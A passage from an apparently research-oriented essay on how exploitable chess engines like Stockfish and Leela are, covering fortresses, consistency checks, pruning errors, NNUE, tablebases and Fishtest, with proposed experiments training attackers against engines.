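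His win came from a two-move tactic. Leela took a pawn with its queen, 16...Qxd4, and Tang answered 17.Bh7+, a bishop check that uncovered an attack on the queen. Leela had spent less than a tenth of a second on the move. Its network rated the capture at 90% and the bishop check at only 10%, so the search hardly examined the check in the time available. Lichess estimated that a quarter of a second would have been enough to avoid the mistake. This loss was a single error caused by having almost no search, while the three fortress draws came from a general weakness that learning had not removed. According to the 2018 blog post on engine weaknesses, Leela moved its pieces aimlessly in closed positions perhaps even more than older engines did, and handled fortresses just as badly.

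### Claims of wins against Stockfish

People still claim to have beaten Stockfish. Judging such a claim requires knowing the engine's version, strength setting and time per move, and whether the player could repeat the win. A phone app that limits Stockfish to a fraction of a second per move is a much weaker opponent than the engine at full strength.

In *How I won Stockfish level 8 from the starting chess position*, Lichess user top_igrok_best gives an unusually detailed account of beating the engine. Level 8 is the site's highest setting for its computer opponent, but the post doesn't give the Stockfish version or the thinking time. The player closed the position, exchanged pieces and set up what he considered a fortress, which the engine evaluated as about two pawns in its own favour. The engine later let him take a pawn for nothing when it could have accepted a fifty-move draw. This looks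 like a mild form of the mistake Rybka made.

The player won because, by his account, the Lichess opponent resigns on move 151 whatever the position, so near the end he needed only to hold out for a few more moves. He says he later did it again as Black with a clock. If his description is right, this is a repeatable way to win games on that site, but Stockfish's play accounts only for the draw. The resignation comes from how the site runs the engine, and as he acknowledges, the method doesn't work against a person secretly using one.

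Help from an older engine hasn't been enough either. In 2014 Nakamura consulted Rybka during two games against Stockfish, and drew one and lost the other. *Can A GM And Rybka Beat Stockfish* describes a similar experiment, in which a grandmaster with Rybka's help soon worried that Stockfish would close the queenside and win a pawn, although closing the position had once been a strategy humans used against engines.

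The record supports only the conclusion that unaided people could once exploit the best chess engines and by about 2010 no longer could, at least at normal time limits. They had few chances to find new exploits. The matches in the table above total 68 games, and after 2006 top grandmasters had little reason to spend months studying an engine they expected to lose to. A computer-trained attacker can play far more games than that in an hour and keep whatever works. Strong Go players also lost to KataGo year after year, until a trained attacker found a plan that people could then copy. That people can't beat Stockfish is therefore weak evidence that such an attacker would fail too.

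## Fortresses and other errors that remain in chess engines

People can no longer beat the best engines, but the engines still make mistakes, and a beginner could spot some of them. In one test, rotating or mirroring the board changed Leela's estimate of a player's winning chances by as much as 69 percentage points, in positions where this makes no difference to the game. An opponent can turn a mistake into an exploit only if it meets three conditions:

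1. The opponent can bring about the position in a real game, although the engine chooses half the moves.
2. The mistake makes the engine play a worse move. An engine that wrongly thinks it is winning loses nothing if it plays the right moves anyway.
3. The engine's later searches don't correct the mistake in time. The engine searches again before every move, so it may notice the problem while it can still avoid it.

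The attack on KataGo must have met all three, because it won nearly every game.

### Penrose's locked position

Fortresses are among the hardest positions for search. The mathematician Roger Penrose proposed an extreme example. White, to move, has a king on e2 and pawns on a2, b3, c4 and c6. Black has a king on a6, a queen on a5, rooks on a4 and b5, bishops on e5, f4 and g3, and pawns on a3, a7, b4, b6 and c5. On the usual count, with 9 points for a queen and 1 for a pawn, Black leads 33 to 4.

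A person can still work out that the position is a draw:

- Black's king, queen, rooks and pawns have no legal moves. They block each other, and White's pawns stop the rest.
- Black can move only the three bishops, which all stand on dark squares and can never leave them. White's pawns all stand on light squares, so the bishops can't capture them.
- White can move the king back and forth between e2 and d1. Both are light squares, so the bishops can't attack it there either.

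The fifty-move rule then gives White a draw. White can lose only by taking a rook or pushing the c-pawn, which lets Black's pieces out.

Suppose an engine looks 40 half-moves ahead. Black is still far ahead at the end of its search lines, so the engine evaluates the position as a win for Black. Repeating the position would be a draw, but Black can avoid that for a long time because the bishops can stand in 2,600 different arrangements. The engine finds the draw only when the end of the fifty-move count, which runs to 100 half-moves, comes within its search. The players must first make 60 half-moves, or 30 moves each, and until then searching a little deeper gives the same wrong evaluation.

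An engine playing Black wouldn't miss a win here, because no bishop move wins. An engine playing White could lose a drawn game by taking a rook, so the second condition can hold, but the first almost certainly can't. Black starts with only one dark-squared bishop, so to reach this position it would have to promote two pawns to bishops and wall in its own queen and rooks.

### How engines score on fortresses

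In *Diversifying AI* (2023), Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues tested engines on 53 such positions. The set included Penrose's position, another by Penrose, variations on both, and other fortresses and blocked positions. Some of the fortresses came from a 2012 paper by Guid and Bratko, who had developed a special method for such positions. An engine solved a position if it correctly evaluated it as a win, draw or loss, within a set margin.

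| Engine | Solved in 2 minutes each | Solved in 20 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 8 (2016) | 30% | 32% |
| Stockfish 15 (2022) | 42% | 57% |
| Crystal 4.1 | 54% | 58% |
| AlphaZero, retrained | 41% | 45% |

Crystal is a version of Stockfish that Joseph Ellis modified for solving puzzles. It includes code for detecting fortresses and discards fewer unusual moves. These changes helped considerably in the shorter test, but after 20 minutes Crystal was only about one position ahead of Stockfish 15. The main Stockfish project has little reason to adopt such code unless it also helps the engine win more test games.

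Stockfish improved a great deal between 2016 and 2022, but it still evaluated more than two in five of these positions incorrectly after 20 minutes on 16 processor threads. The developers have released new versions since then, so these figures may be out of date.

The test scored only how engines evaluated positions. In Penrose's second position, White has only two legal moves, and both draw. The network of a briefly trained AlphaZero rated the position as winning for White, but it had no wrong move to play. Zahavy and colleagues also describe a 2021 study by the grandmaster Hedinn Steingrimsson, who tested Leela on fortresses with a million simulations per position. In many cases Leela missed the right move because it hadn't explored it enough. In others it found the right move despite misjudging the position, so the error didn't harm its play.

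These errors seem to come from a lack of experience. The briefly trained AlphaZero solved 4% of the 53 positions. When half of its self-play games started from puzzle positions, without the solutions, it solved 96%. When some of those games also started with the fifty-move count partly used up, it solved all of them.

The network's training didn't transfer well to unfamiliar fortresses. After training on 36 of the positions, it solved 88% of the other 17 when these were variations of positions it had trained on. But when training excluded the original Penrose position and all its variations, it solved only 12% of them. So self-play can teach a network to recognise a fortress, but only if similar fortresses come up in training.

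### Could an opponent use a fortress?

Positions that never come up in self-play are usually hard for an opponent to reach too, but an opponent who aims for them may succeed. Nakamura reached a fortress against Rybka, and Andrew Tang built fortresses to draw three one-minute games against an early version of Leela. More recently, according to Zahavy and colleagues, Nakamura used similar tactics to draw with Mittens, a chess program. The players did this mostly in very fast games.

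Fortresses can also meet the third condition, because searching deeper may not help until the game is close to a draw under the fifty-move rule. By then the fortress is complete, and the engine can't take back the moves that allowed it.

The second condition is harder to meet. A winning engine may allow a fortress because it overvalues extra material that will be useless, and so lose half a point. To exploit this mistake, the opponent must first reach a worse position without losing outright. As with Nakamura's one-minute draws, half a point a game isn't enough. To score more, the opponent needs the engine to avoid the draw and ruin its own position, as Rybka did in 2008.

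The solve rates above don't show whether Stockfish 15 would do the same. A direct test would start it in blocked positions where it has extra material and the fifty-move limit is close, then measure how often it makes a losing pawn move or sacrifice. A high rate would matter much more than a wrong evaluation, especially if an opponent could reach those positions from the start of the game.

### Checks that don't require knowing the right answer

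Fortress tests work because people know the correct result. In most positions nobody does, but it's still possible to catch an engine contradicting itself. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, compared pairs of positions that should have the same evaluation. If an engine's two evaluations differ widely, at least one of them must be wrong. They used four checks:

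- **Board transformations.** If there are no pawns and neither side can castle, rotating or reflecting the board changes nothing.
- **Position mirroring.** Giving White's setup to Black and Black's to White, with the other player now to move, changes nothing either.
- **Forced moves.** If a player has only one legal move, the evaluation should be the same before and after it.
- **Recommended moves.** After the engine plays the move it considers best, its evaluation should stay about the same.

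They ran the checks on Leela 0.29, a version current in early 2023, and limited it to 400 nodes per position. Leela's evaluations run from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. The first check used 200,000 randomly generated positions without pawns, and each of the others used 400,000 middlegame positions from master games. The table shows how often the two evaluations differed by more than a given amount.

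| Check | More than 0.05 | More than 0.1 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board transformations | 20.2% | 6.1% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Recommended moves | 19.5% | 2.6% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Forced moves | 6.3% | 0.4% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Position mirroring | 0.4% | 0.07% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

A difference of 0.5 equals the gap between an even position and one where the player expects to score 75%. Leela showed a difference this large in about 180 of the pawnless positions and after about 120 of the moves it recommended.

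Most of these failures don't meet the first two conditions. Random positions without pawns hardly ever arise in games between strong players. And in a real game Leela evaluates each position in only one orientation, so getting different evaluations for two orientations doesn't show that it would choose a bad move in either.

The recommended-move check comes closest to finding exploitable errors, because it uses positions from real games and the engine's own choice of move. In one of those positions, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended moving a rook to e8. After that move, it put Black's chances at 0%, because White could now force checkmate. But a large drop doesn't always mean that the move was bad. The position may already have been lost, and Leela may have needed to search one move further to detect it.

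### More nodes and a deliberate search for failures

Failures of the recommended-move check became 3 to 6.6 times rarer when Leela searched 3,200 nodes instead of 400. The share of positions with a difference above 0.1 fell from 2.6% to 0.5%, and the share with a difference above 0.25 fell from 0.2% to 0.03%. At 3,200 nodes, fewer than 0.01% of positions had a difference above 0.5, and none had one above 0.75. With a single node, which means no search, 3.2% had a difference above 0.5.

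Even 3,200 nodes is a very small search. *Chess AI* (Maharaj, Polson and Turk, 2021) gives Leela's average speed in the final of a leading engine tournament in March 2021 as about 140,000 nodes a second. At that speed, Leela searches 400 nodes in about 0.003 seconds, 3,200 in about 0.02 seconds and 8.4 million in a minute. If differences above 0.25 kept getting rarer at the same rate, they would occur in roughly one position in four million after a minute of search. This is only a rough estimate, because the measurements stop far short of 8.4 million nodes, but it suggests that further search would correct most of these mistakes at normal time limits.

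An attacker wouldn't choose positions at random, so Fluri and colleagues tried a genetic algorithm, which improves a set of positions by repeatedly combining and changing those that work best. It started with 1,000 random pawnless positions and favoured those where rotating the board by 180 degrees changed Leela's evaluation most. It ran for up to 20 rounds before starting again. Leela used 1,600 nodes per position in this test.

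In a random sample, 0.05% of positions had a difference above 0.5. The genetic algorithm raised this to between 0.2% and 0.5% in three runs, four to ten times the random rate, but it found fewer positions with a difference above 0.05. A deliberate search is therefore good at finding rare, severe errors, which is what an attacker needs. But the algorithm could place the pieces anywhere, while an opponent has to reach the position through legal moves as Leela tries to win. This test doesn't show that anyone could do that.

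### The same checks on Stockfish

Stockfish 15.1 could use either NNUE or the older hand-written evaluation. Fluri and colleagues adjusted each version's node limit until it was about as strong as Leela with 400 nodes. The NNUE version needed about 81,000 nodes. The hand-written version needed about 4.1 million, although they also give this figure as 1.4 million. They also tested the hand-written version with only 81,000 nodes. The table shows how often the two evaluations differed by more than 0.5.

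| Check | NNUE, 81,000 nodes | Hand-written, full node limit | Hand-written, 81,000 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended moves | 1.1% | 0.2% | 1.2% |
| Position mirroring | 0.9% | 0.2% | 1.0% |
| Forced moves | 0.8% | 0.4% | 1.9% |
| Board transformations | 1.8% | 0.4% | 6.9% |

These percentages are much higher than Leela's, but the two engines' scales aren't comparable. Leela gives a score of 1 only when it has found a forced checkmate, while Stockfish's converted score reaches 1 once a win is likely enough, which makes the differences in Stockfish's evaluations look larger.

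The comparison between versions of Stockfish is more useful. At equal strength, the version with the cruder evaluation gave contradictory judgments less often. That advantage disappeared when it was limited to 81,000 nodes, so the extra search probably explains it. Fluri and colleagues call this only slight evidence. The tournament version of Stockfish examined about 150 million nodes a second, so it would search 81,000 nodes in about half a millisecond. The test shows that Stockfish's quick judgments are sometimes badly wrong, but it is weak evidence about the moves Stockfish makes in a serious game.

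Endgames with few pieces allow a stricter test, because tablebases give the exact result. In *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?*, Sadmine, Husna and Müller tested Stockfish 15.1 and Leela 0.29 without search, with Stockfish set to a rating of 2850. In won positions with a queen and rook against a single pawn, Stockfish gave up the win 0.26% of the time. In 87% of those cases, one of its pieces was attacking the pawn, and a beginner would probably have captured it.

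Opponents can reach endings like this, and the mistakes change the result, so the first two conditions hold. The third does not, because both engines made far fewer mistakes in the four types of ending where Sadmine and colleagues also allowed 400 nodes of search, and an engine with tablebases can look up the right move.

### Plaskett's puzzle and the cost of pruning

Pruning can hide a winning move even from a long search. The best-known test of this is a puzzle that the Dutch composer Gijs van Breukelen created in 1970. The English grandmaster Jim Plaskett showed it to players at a tournament in Brussels in 1987, and only Mikhail Tal, a former world champion, solved it. White is behind in material but can win with

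1.Nf6+ Kg7 2.Nh5+ Kg6 3.Bc2+ Kxh5 4.d8=Q

On move 3 White gives up the knight for no apparent gain. The original puzzle contained a small error that let Black escape checkmate, though White still won. Moving one black knight from g5 to h8 corrects the error and lets White force checkmate in 15 moves.

Maharaj and colleagues gave the puzzle to Stockfish 14, released in 2021, on an ordinary desktop or laptop processor. After 77 seconds, at a depth of 30 half-moves, it rated Black almost three pawns ahead, and the winning move wasn't among its top five. After 18 minutes, at depth 39, it had found the move and rated White four pawns ahead. In the corrected version of the puzzle, it found the checkmate after 24 minutes, at depth 37.

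They think the likely cause is a method called late move reductions. The engine sorts the moves by how promising they look, then searches the first few to full depth and the rest less deeply. This saves a lot of time because the best move is usually near the top of the list. But White's third move here gives up a piece when White is already behind, so it probably comes near the bottom.

Suppose the engine takes three half-moves off the search whenever it reaches such a move. At a stated depth of 30, it would search only 27 half-moves along the winning line and stop before the checkmate, which is about 30 half-moves away. Because White is missing a knight, it would evaluate the position as losing for White. At a stated depth of 33, it would find the checkmate. Stockfish's actual reductions are more complicated, but in the corrected puzzle it needed a stated depth about seven half-moves greater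 than the length of the winning line.

Stockfish also discards some moves completely, for example when a position looks much worse than one the player could have chosen instead. It stops doing this above a certain depth. Pruning errors therefore tend to disappear as the search continues, whereas a fortress can look like a win at every depth until the search reaches a draw under the fifty-move rule.

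Leela did worse on the corrected puzzle. After 60 million nodes it still evaluated White as losing and rated the winning move below several others. Its network gave that move a 7.4% chance of being best and gave a knight capture on e3 15.8%. The search used 92.5% of its nodes on the capture and 7.4% on the winning move. When the researchers played the first move for it, Leela found the checkmate in 5.5 million nodes, while Stockfish needed about 500 million from the same position.

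Pruning errors like this one could meet the second and third conditions. An engine playing Black might have a choice between entering the puzzle position and playing a safer line. It evaluates the puzzle position as almost three pawns in Black's favor, so it enters. Once White has played the first move, Black can no longer escape, however well the engine searches from then on.

The first condition is hard to meet because the trick depends on the exact placement of every piece, and an opponent would have to find such a position many moves in advance and lead the engine into it. Stockfish also needed only about 1.9 billion nodes to solve the puzzle, which would take about 13 seconds at the tournament speed given above. An opponent who could regularly find wins that Stockfish misses under those conditions would probably just be a stronger player.

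### Solutions that Leela's network finds and discards

Leela's network guides its search by giving every legal move a probability. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) studied a Leela network that processes the position through 15 layers to produce these probabilities. To see how the network arrives at its choice, they calculated which move it would have chosen after each layer.

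The later layers generally improved play. In a tournament between versions that stopped at different layers and played without search, the full network was rated about 600 points above the version that stopped one layer earlier. Yet in many puzzles an earlier layer ranked the right move first and the full network chose another. The researchers collected 8,648 of these cases, which they call forgotten puzzles. In 87% of them the winning line involved a sacrifice, and in 68% the network chose a quiet move instead. Nearly half ended in checkmate, about half of those in two moves.

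The network still looked ahead in the puzzles it failed to solve. The researchers could predict the third move of the solution from its internal calculations with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in puzzles it solved. But its last layers increasingly favoured moves that protected its own king and reduced the opponent's threats.

To test whether a preference for caution made the network fail the forgotten puzzles, researchers altered the values inside a late layer so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats. The altered network solved 71.7% of these puzzles. On a separate, general set of 10,000 puzzles, it solved 519 that the original network had missed but failed 129 that the original had solved. Caution probably helps in most games, but it leads the network to choose the wrong move in positions where only a sacrifice wins.

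The network doesn't choose Leela's moves alone, however. Sandmann and colleagues also ran the complete engine on the forgotten puzzles with different amounts of search:

| Nodes | Puzzles where Leela played the right first move |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0% |
| 8 | 53.7% |
| 32 | 78.3% |
| 128 | 92.0% |
| 800 | 97.8% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% |

Search works so quickly here because the network also evaluates positions, and its evaluations were usually right. In 97% of the forgotten puzzles, it rated the position after the winning move above the position after its first-choice move. Once the search tries the winning move, the higher evaluation favors exploring it further.

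The first condition may well hold for some of these mistakes, because Lichess takes its puzzles from real games. The second holds when Leela plays without search. The third fails almost completely, since 2,048 nodes take about 0.015 seconds at tournament speed. Tang's one win against Leela came from a similar mistake, in a game where Leela had almost no time to search.

In 71 of the forgotten puzzles, Leela didn't find the right move at any of the tested search limits. The researchers also ran the search that Leela uses in training, which typically stopped after about 860 nodes and missed the solution in 49 puzzles. In most of those 49, the network had given the winning move a low probability and also evaluated the position after it as lost, which made the search unlikely to examine it further. This combination is the most useful kind of mistake for an attacker, because search is slow to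 correct it. But these puzzles are separate tactical positions. To exploit them, an opponent would need to find a pattern they share and a way to reach it against an engine that thinks for much longer than a few hundredths of a second.

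## What search, learned evaluation and endgame tables each add to a chess engine

Without search, Leela's network missed thousands of winning sacrifices, and a search of 2,048 nodes found nearly all of them. An engine's strength comes from combining evaluation with search and, in some endings, stored exact results. Developers have many times measured what each part adds by removing or weakening it and playing the modified engine against the full one, often over tens of thousands of games. These tests have almost always measured strength. A part that hardly changes the average result could still matter a great deal against an opponent who seeks out the engine's worst positions.

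### Two designs in late 2026

Stockfish combines a small network with a very large search. Its developers say version 18 can examine over 500 million positions a second on the fastest hardware. Leela has a much larger network and searches far fewer positions. The Leela network that Sandmann and colleagues studied has 15 layers, and each layer represents each of the 64 squares with 768 numbers. In January 2021, according to *The neural network of the Stockfish chess engine*, Leela evaluated about 40,000 positions a second and Stockfish about 50 million.

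The two approaches produce engines of roughly similar strength. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu, 2026) reports that the volunteer testers of the Computer Chess Rating Lists (CCRL) rated Stockfish at 3652 and Leela at 3444 in April 2026, in games at 40 moves per 15 minutes. That gap corresponds to an expected score of 77% for Stockfish. The two engines are nearly level on CCRL's list for Fischer random chess, in which the pieces behind the pawns start in shuffled positions. Banks (2026), in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, gives Stockfish 18 a rating of 4093 and Leela 4080 on that list, with margins of error of 9 and 21 points. A third engine, Reckless, was slightly ahead at 4101.

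The two lists have separate scales, so a rating of 4093 on one doesn't indicate better play than 3652 on the other. Leela's rating also depends on its graphics card and the network the testers load, which may explain part of the difference between the gaps. Stockfish 19 had just entered CCRL's tests in September. Its developers measured a gain of up to 44 points over version 18.

### What NNUE added in 2020

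For a while Stockfish contained both its old hand-written evaluation and NNUE, so the developers could change the evaluation without changing the search. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* reports two large matches between the two versions from August 2020. In 60,000 games at 10 seconds a side plus 0.1 seconds a move, the NNUE version won 24,193 and lost 8,543, a lead of 93 Elo points. In 40,000 games with twice the time and eight processor threads, it led by 89.

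NNUE led by 93 points while examining only about half as many positions a second, so the lead understates how much better it judged positions. Older tests in Stockfish's *Useful data* imply that eight times as much thinking time was worth about 390 points at the faster of these time limits, or 130 for each doubling. At that rate, NNUE would have led by more than 200 points if it had examined as many positions as its opponent. This estimate is rough because the tests used different versions of Stockfish.

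A large network would have slowed the search far more. Yu Nasu introduced NNUE in 2018 for shogi, or Japanese chess. It saves time mainly by reusing most of the previous calculation after each move. *Stockfish NNUE* describes the version that Stockfish first adopted. The network has two halves, one for each king. Each half has 41,024 inputs, one for every combination of its king's square with another piece's type, colour and square. At most about 30 are active at once, because a game starts with 30 pieces besides the kings. Each input has a list of 256 weights, and the network adds up the lists of the active inputs.

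Suppose White begins by moving a knight from g1 to f3. In each half, the engine subtracts the list for a white knight on g1 and adds the list for one on f3. This takes 4 × 256 = 1,024 additions and subtractions, whereas adding up all the lists from scratch would take 30 × 2 × 256 = 15,360. The later layers then use about 17,400 multiplications to turn the 512 sums into a score, so the shortcut cuts the total from about 32,800 operations to 18,500. A king move takes more operations because it changes every active input in that king's half.

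In August 2023 the developers switched this shortcut off to measure its effect. Stockfish's speed fell by 46%, and it lost 68 points at 60 seconds a side. The evaluation gave the same scores as before, so the whole loss came from searching fewer positions.

### How the network learns, and from whom

The first Stockfish networks learned from millions of positions that an engine had searched to a moderate depth. They learned to predict the result of a search without running one. Leela's network also learns from its own search, as AlphaZero's did. An engine with search turned off during a game therefore still has some of the benefit of search in its evaluation.

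Stockfish's networks now also learn from Leela's evaluations. The developers trained version 18's networks on over 100 billion positions evaluated by Leela. For version 19, they used hundreds of billions of positions and had a strong Leela network rescore all of them. This clearly makes Stockfish stronger, but it weakens the case that each engine can catch the other's mistakes. If Leela's network misjudges some kind of blocked position, Stockfish's network may learn the same mistake, just as some backgammon programs may have learned GNU Backgammon's mistakes. An attacker who found a weakness in one engine could then try it on the other.

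Improvements to the evaluation since 2020 have been smaller and harder to achieve. Version 18 added inputs that show which pieces attack which others, after more than half a year of work. The wins and losses in the developers' tests, listed in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20251112-0949* (2025), correspond to a gain of about 2 points in the fastest games, 4 at 60 seconds a side and 7 at the slowest setting. These sizes are approximate because each test stopped as soon as the result was clear enough. The pattern still makes sense, because a more detailed evaluation slows the engine somewhat, which matters less when it has more time. In August 2026 the developers accepted a slightly slower network for the same reason, according to Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260819-1620* (2026).

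### Playing without search

A good enough network can play strong chess without looking ahead. Ruoss and colleagues at DeepMind trained a network with 270 million weights in 2024, and Dionisopoulos and colleagues report that it reached a blitz rating of 2895 on Lichess. Sandmann and colleagues entered Leela's network on the same site, where it played its highest-rated move, apart from some deliberate randomness in the first five moves. The table lists these results alongside those of the complete engines.

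| Player | Search | Rating | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's network | None | 2895 | Lichess blitz |
| Leela's network | None | 2099 | Lichess blitz |
| Leela | Full | 3444 | CCRL, 40 moves in 15 minutes |
| Stockfish | Full | 3652 | CCRL, 40 moves in 15 minutes |

The difference between 3444 and 2099 does not measure the value of search, because the two ratings come from different pools and time limits, and probably from different Leela networks. Even the two Lichess ratings are hard to compare, because the networks may have faced quite different opponents.

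An engine with a weaker evaluation can reach the same strength as one with a better evaluation by searching more. Fluri and colleagues found node limits at which Leela and the two versions of Stockfish were about equally strong. By this rough measure, one evaluation by Leela's network was equivalent to about 200 by NNUE, and one by NNUE was equivalent to between 17 and 50 by the hand-written formula, depending on which of their two figures for that version is right.

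### Strength against search effort

The Stockfish developers measured the value of extra search by playing version 17 against version 14 and giving version 14 more and more time. For a given version on the same hardware, the number of nodes searched rises roughly in proportion to time. The table shows version 17's lead in rating points. The games in the first two columns of results began from openings that favoured one side, which reduces draws. The games in the last column began from an ordinary set of three-move openings.

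| Time given to version 14 | 10 seconds a side, uneven openings | 60 seconds a side, uneven openings | 60 seconds a side, ordinary openings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as version 17 | 165 | 164 | 72 |
| 4 times as much | 42 | 88 | 19 |
| 6 times as much | 7 | 63 | 12 |
| 8 times as much | −18 | 46 | 7 |

When its time went from equal to its opponent's to four times as much, version 14 gained about 124 points in the fastest games, 76 in the slower ones and 52 in the slower games from ordinary openings. Doubling that to eight times as much added 59, 42 and 12 points. Extra search helps less as the games get longer, and much less when the opening leaves both sides a comfortable draw. In an older test at 60 seconds a side, a copy of Stockfish given eight times as long as another won 561 games, drew 434 and lost 5.

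A curve may flatten while the engine still makes mistakes, because the other engine rarely punishes them. In Go, extra search made KataGo stronger against ordinary opponents, but the attack on KataGo kept winning even when KataGo searched far more positions than usual.

The benefit of extra search also depends on where the engine uses it. Stockfish normally concentrates on finding the single best move. When the developers made it work out the five best moves in full, always to a depth of 18 half-moves, its play improved by 64 points. In games with a fixed time limit, the same setting made version 15.1 about 235 points weaker, because the additional work left less time to search deeply. Looking at fewer moves is therefore better for winning matches. But the fixed-depth result suggests that some mistakes at a given depth come from neglecting alternatives, and Plaskett's puzzle is an extreme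 example.

### Endgame tables and average strength

Stockfish uses tablebases in two ways. While searching, it looks up any position with few enough pieces. Once the game itself reaches such a position, it keeps only the moves that preserve the win or draw and searches among those. The table below shows the rating points gained by adding all tablebases for up to six pieces, in games at 10 seconds a side from uneven openings. Each figure has a margin of error of about 1.5 points.

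| Stockfish version | Gain from tablebases |
|---|---|
| 8 | 15.8 |
| 11 | 15.8 |
| 12 | 7.2 |
| 13 | 11.1 |
| 14 | 7.3 |
| 15 | 2.7 |
| 17.1 | 1.3 |

The figure for version 17.1 comes from *Brand-new Stockfish tablebase test* (Uski, 2025). The copy without tables scored 49.82% over 50,000 games, so the tables may have added nothing. Stockfish read the tables from a fast disk in that test, whereas in the earlier tests they were already in memory.

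The gain from the tables halved in version 12, the first release with NNUE, probably because the network and search now handle most of these endings correctly without help. The tables also grow very quickly with each extra piece. In *8man Endgame Tablebases ELO gain?*, dangi12012 lists 939 mebibytes for the five-piece set, 149 gibibytes for six and 16.7 tebibytes for seven, and asks whether that much storage is justified. It now seems unjustified if the aim is to raise average strength.

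### Endgame tables and the worst case

Endgame tables could matter more for exploitability than for average rating. Suppose that without tables Stockfish mishandles one type of ending, which comes up in one game in 1,000, and loses half a point each time. Its average score falls by 0.05 percentage points, or about a third of a rating point, which is too small to detect in a match of 50,000 games. If an attacker could reach the ending in half of all games, Stockfish would lose a quarter of a point per game on average. Against an otherwise equal opponent, that is a deficit of nearly 200 rating points.

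An attacker gains nothing by reaching an ending that is in the tables, because the engine will keep any win or draw it has against every possible reply. This holds even under the fifty-move rule. revoof explains that the Syzygy tables direct the engine toward the next winning capture or pawn move instead of the quickest checkmate. In this small part of chess, Stockfish has the same kind of protection that a proof gives a checkers program.

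That protection is worth less if an attacker can get a winning position before the tables apply. Tables don't help in a blocked position with 20 pieces, or in an ending that is already lost when the engine reaches it. They also can't remove many errors if Stockfish already plays nearly all of the endings they cover correctly, as the match results suggest it does in ordinary games. An attacker would need to find the endings it misplays and then a way to reach them.

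### A faster evaluation that misjudged a fortress

A change to Stockfish shows how an engine's average strength and its worst-case performance can diverge. Soon after adopting NNUE in 2020, the developers limited it to positions with fairly equal material and used the faster hand-written evaluation elsewhere. This saved time and gained about 20 rating points, presumably because a large material advantage usually decides the game and a rough estimate is enough. Version 16.1 replaced the hand-written evaluation with a second, smaller network for positions with a large difference in material.

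This reasoning fails in a fortress, where the extra material doesn't win. In one game played to test removing the small network, the existing version seemed to misjudge a fortress. The material difference had sent all the positions to the small network, according to the developers' notes in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260504-0632* (2026).

The developers removed the small network in May 2026, although the new version failed two tests meant to catch losses of strength. It won 99,181 games and lost 99,760 in the longer test, a deficit of about half a rating point, and was about 3 points worse in fast games. They removed the network mainly because maintaining two kinds was a burden, and mentioned the fortress only as a bonus. If they had relied only on tests like these, they would have kept the small network and its misjudgment. Nobody has shown that an opponent could have exploited the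 mistake, or that the main network judges every such fortress correctly.

Changes to the search can help with such positions too. The developers say, without giving figures, that version 18 detects stalemates and evaluates fortresses significantly better than earlier versions. They credit this partly to a method that uses patterns found during the search to correct the network's evaluations.

### Testing exploitability one ingredient at a time

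Some published experiments partly separate the effects of these components on an engine's errors. Fluri and colleagues varied both search and evaluation, and Sadmine and colleagues counted the wins thrown away in small endings with and without search. In both studies, the researchers chose the positions, so the results don't show which positions an opponent could bring about in a game.

A direct test of how evaluation affects exploitability would use two engines that are equally strong but evaluate positions differently. If one were weaker, it might lose more because it plays worse. Fluri and colleagues' Stockfish settings would be good targets, with NNUE at 81,000 nodes and the hand-written evaluation at 4.1 million. Researchers could train a separate attacker against each, using the same computing budget. If one attacker scored 55% and the other 90%, the two evaluations would differ greatly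 in how easy they are to exploit, despite the engines' equal strength in ordinary play.

The amount of computation looks manageable. At speeds the Stockfish developers have measured on a desktop processor, the NNUE target would need roughly 1,400 core-hours to play its side of a million 80-move games, and the hand-written one about 40,000. The attacker would need additional computation to choose its moves and to train. Researchers could also try any successful attack on Leela to see whether the shared training data had produced shared weaknesses.

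Researchers could test how well search protects an engine by keeping one Leela network, raising its limit from 400 nodes to 3,200, then to 100,000 and beyond, and continuing to train the attacker at each step. If an attack worked at 400 nodes but failed at 3,200, it would have relied on a mistake that the extra search corrects. If it still worked at 100,000, while the attacker lost to ordinary engines of similar strength, that would point to a mistake that search doesn't correct. Without the further training, the attacker might fail only because the engine now chose different moves, which would make the result misleading.

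Tablebases would let researchers calculate Stockfish's exploitability exactly in a small enough ending. Stockfish's move would depend only on the position if they ran it without tables, gave it a fixed number of nodes, cleared its memory before each move, and left out the fifty-move rule and repetitions. They could then record its move in every position of the ending and work backwards as in retrograde analysis, with Stockfish's moves fixed and its opponent free to choose. This would identify every position where the opponent can get a better result than it could against perfect play. At 81,000 nodes a move, recording Stockfish's moves in a million positions would take about 17 hours on one processor core.

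## Engine matches and mass self-testing as a source of robustness

Stockfish has played an enormous number of games against altered copies of itself, and rival developers have spent years trying to beat it. This competition should have removed many weaknesses, much as adversarial training does when developers train an attacker against the current program and then train the program on the games it lost. But it would have removed only the weaknesses that lost it points in games the engines actually played.

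### How Fishtest decides

Stockfish's developers test their changes on Fishtest, where volunteers run a worker program that plays games between the changed version and the current one. Stockfish's *Creating my first test* tells contributors to submit each idea as a separate test. A change usually has to pass a test at a short time limit and then another at a longer one.

Fishtest plays games in pairs from the same opening, and the engines swap colours for the second game. According to Stockfish's *Fishtest Mathematics*, Fishtest counts five possible results for each pair, from two losses to two wins. If an opening strongly favours White, each engine tends to win once, which cancels out much of the opening's effect. Fishtest also uses statistical checks to look for volunteers' machines that return abnormal results.

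Fishtest doesn't fix the number of games in advance. It uses a sequential probability ratio test, which compares two hypotheses: that the change is worth a small amount a, and that it is worth a larger amount b. As results arrive, Fishtest calculates how much more likely they are under b than under a, and takes the logarithm of that ratio. Allowing a 5% chance of error in each direction gives thresholds of

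±ln(0.95 / 0.05) = ±ln 19 ≈ ±2.94

The change passes at the upper threshold, when the results are about 19 times as likely under b, and fails at the lower one.

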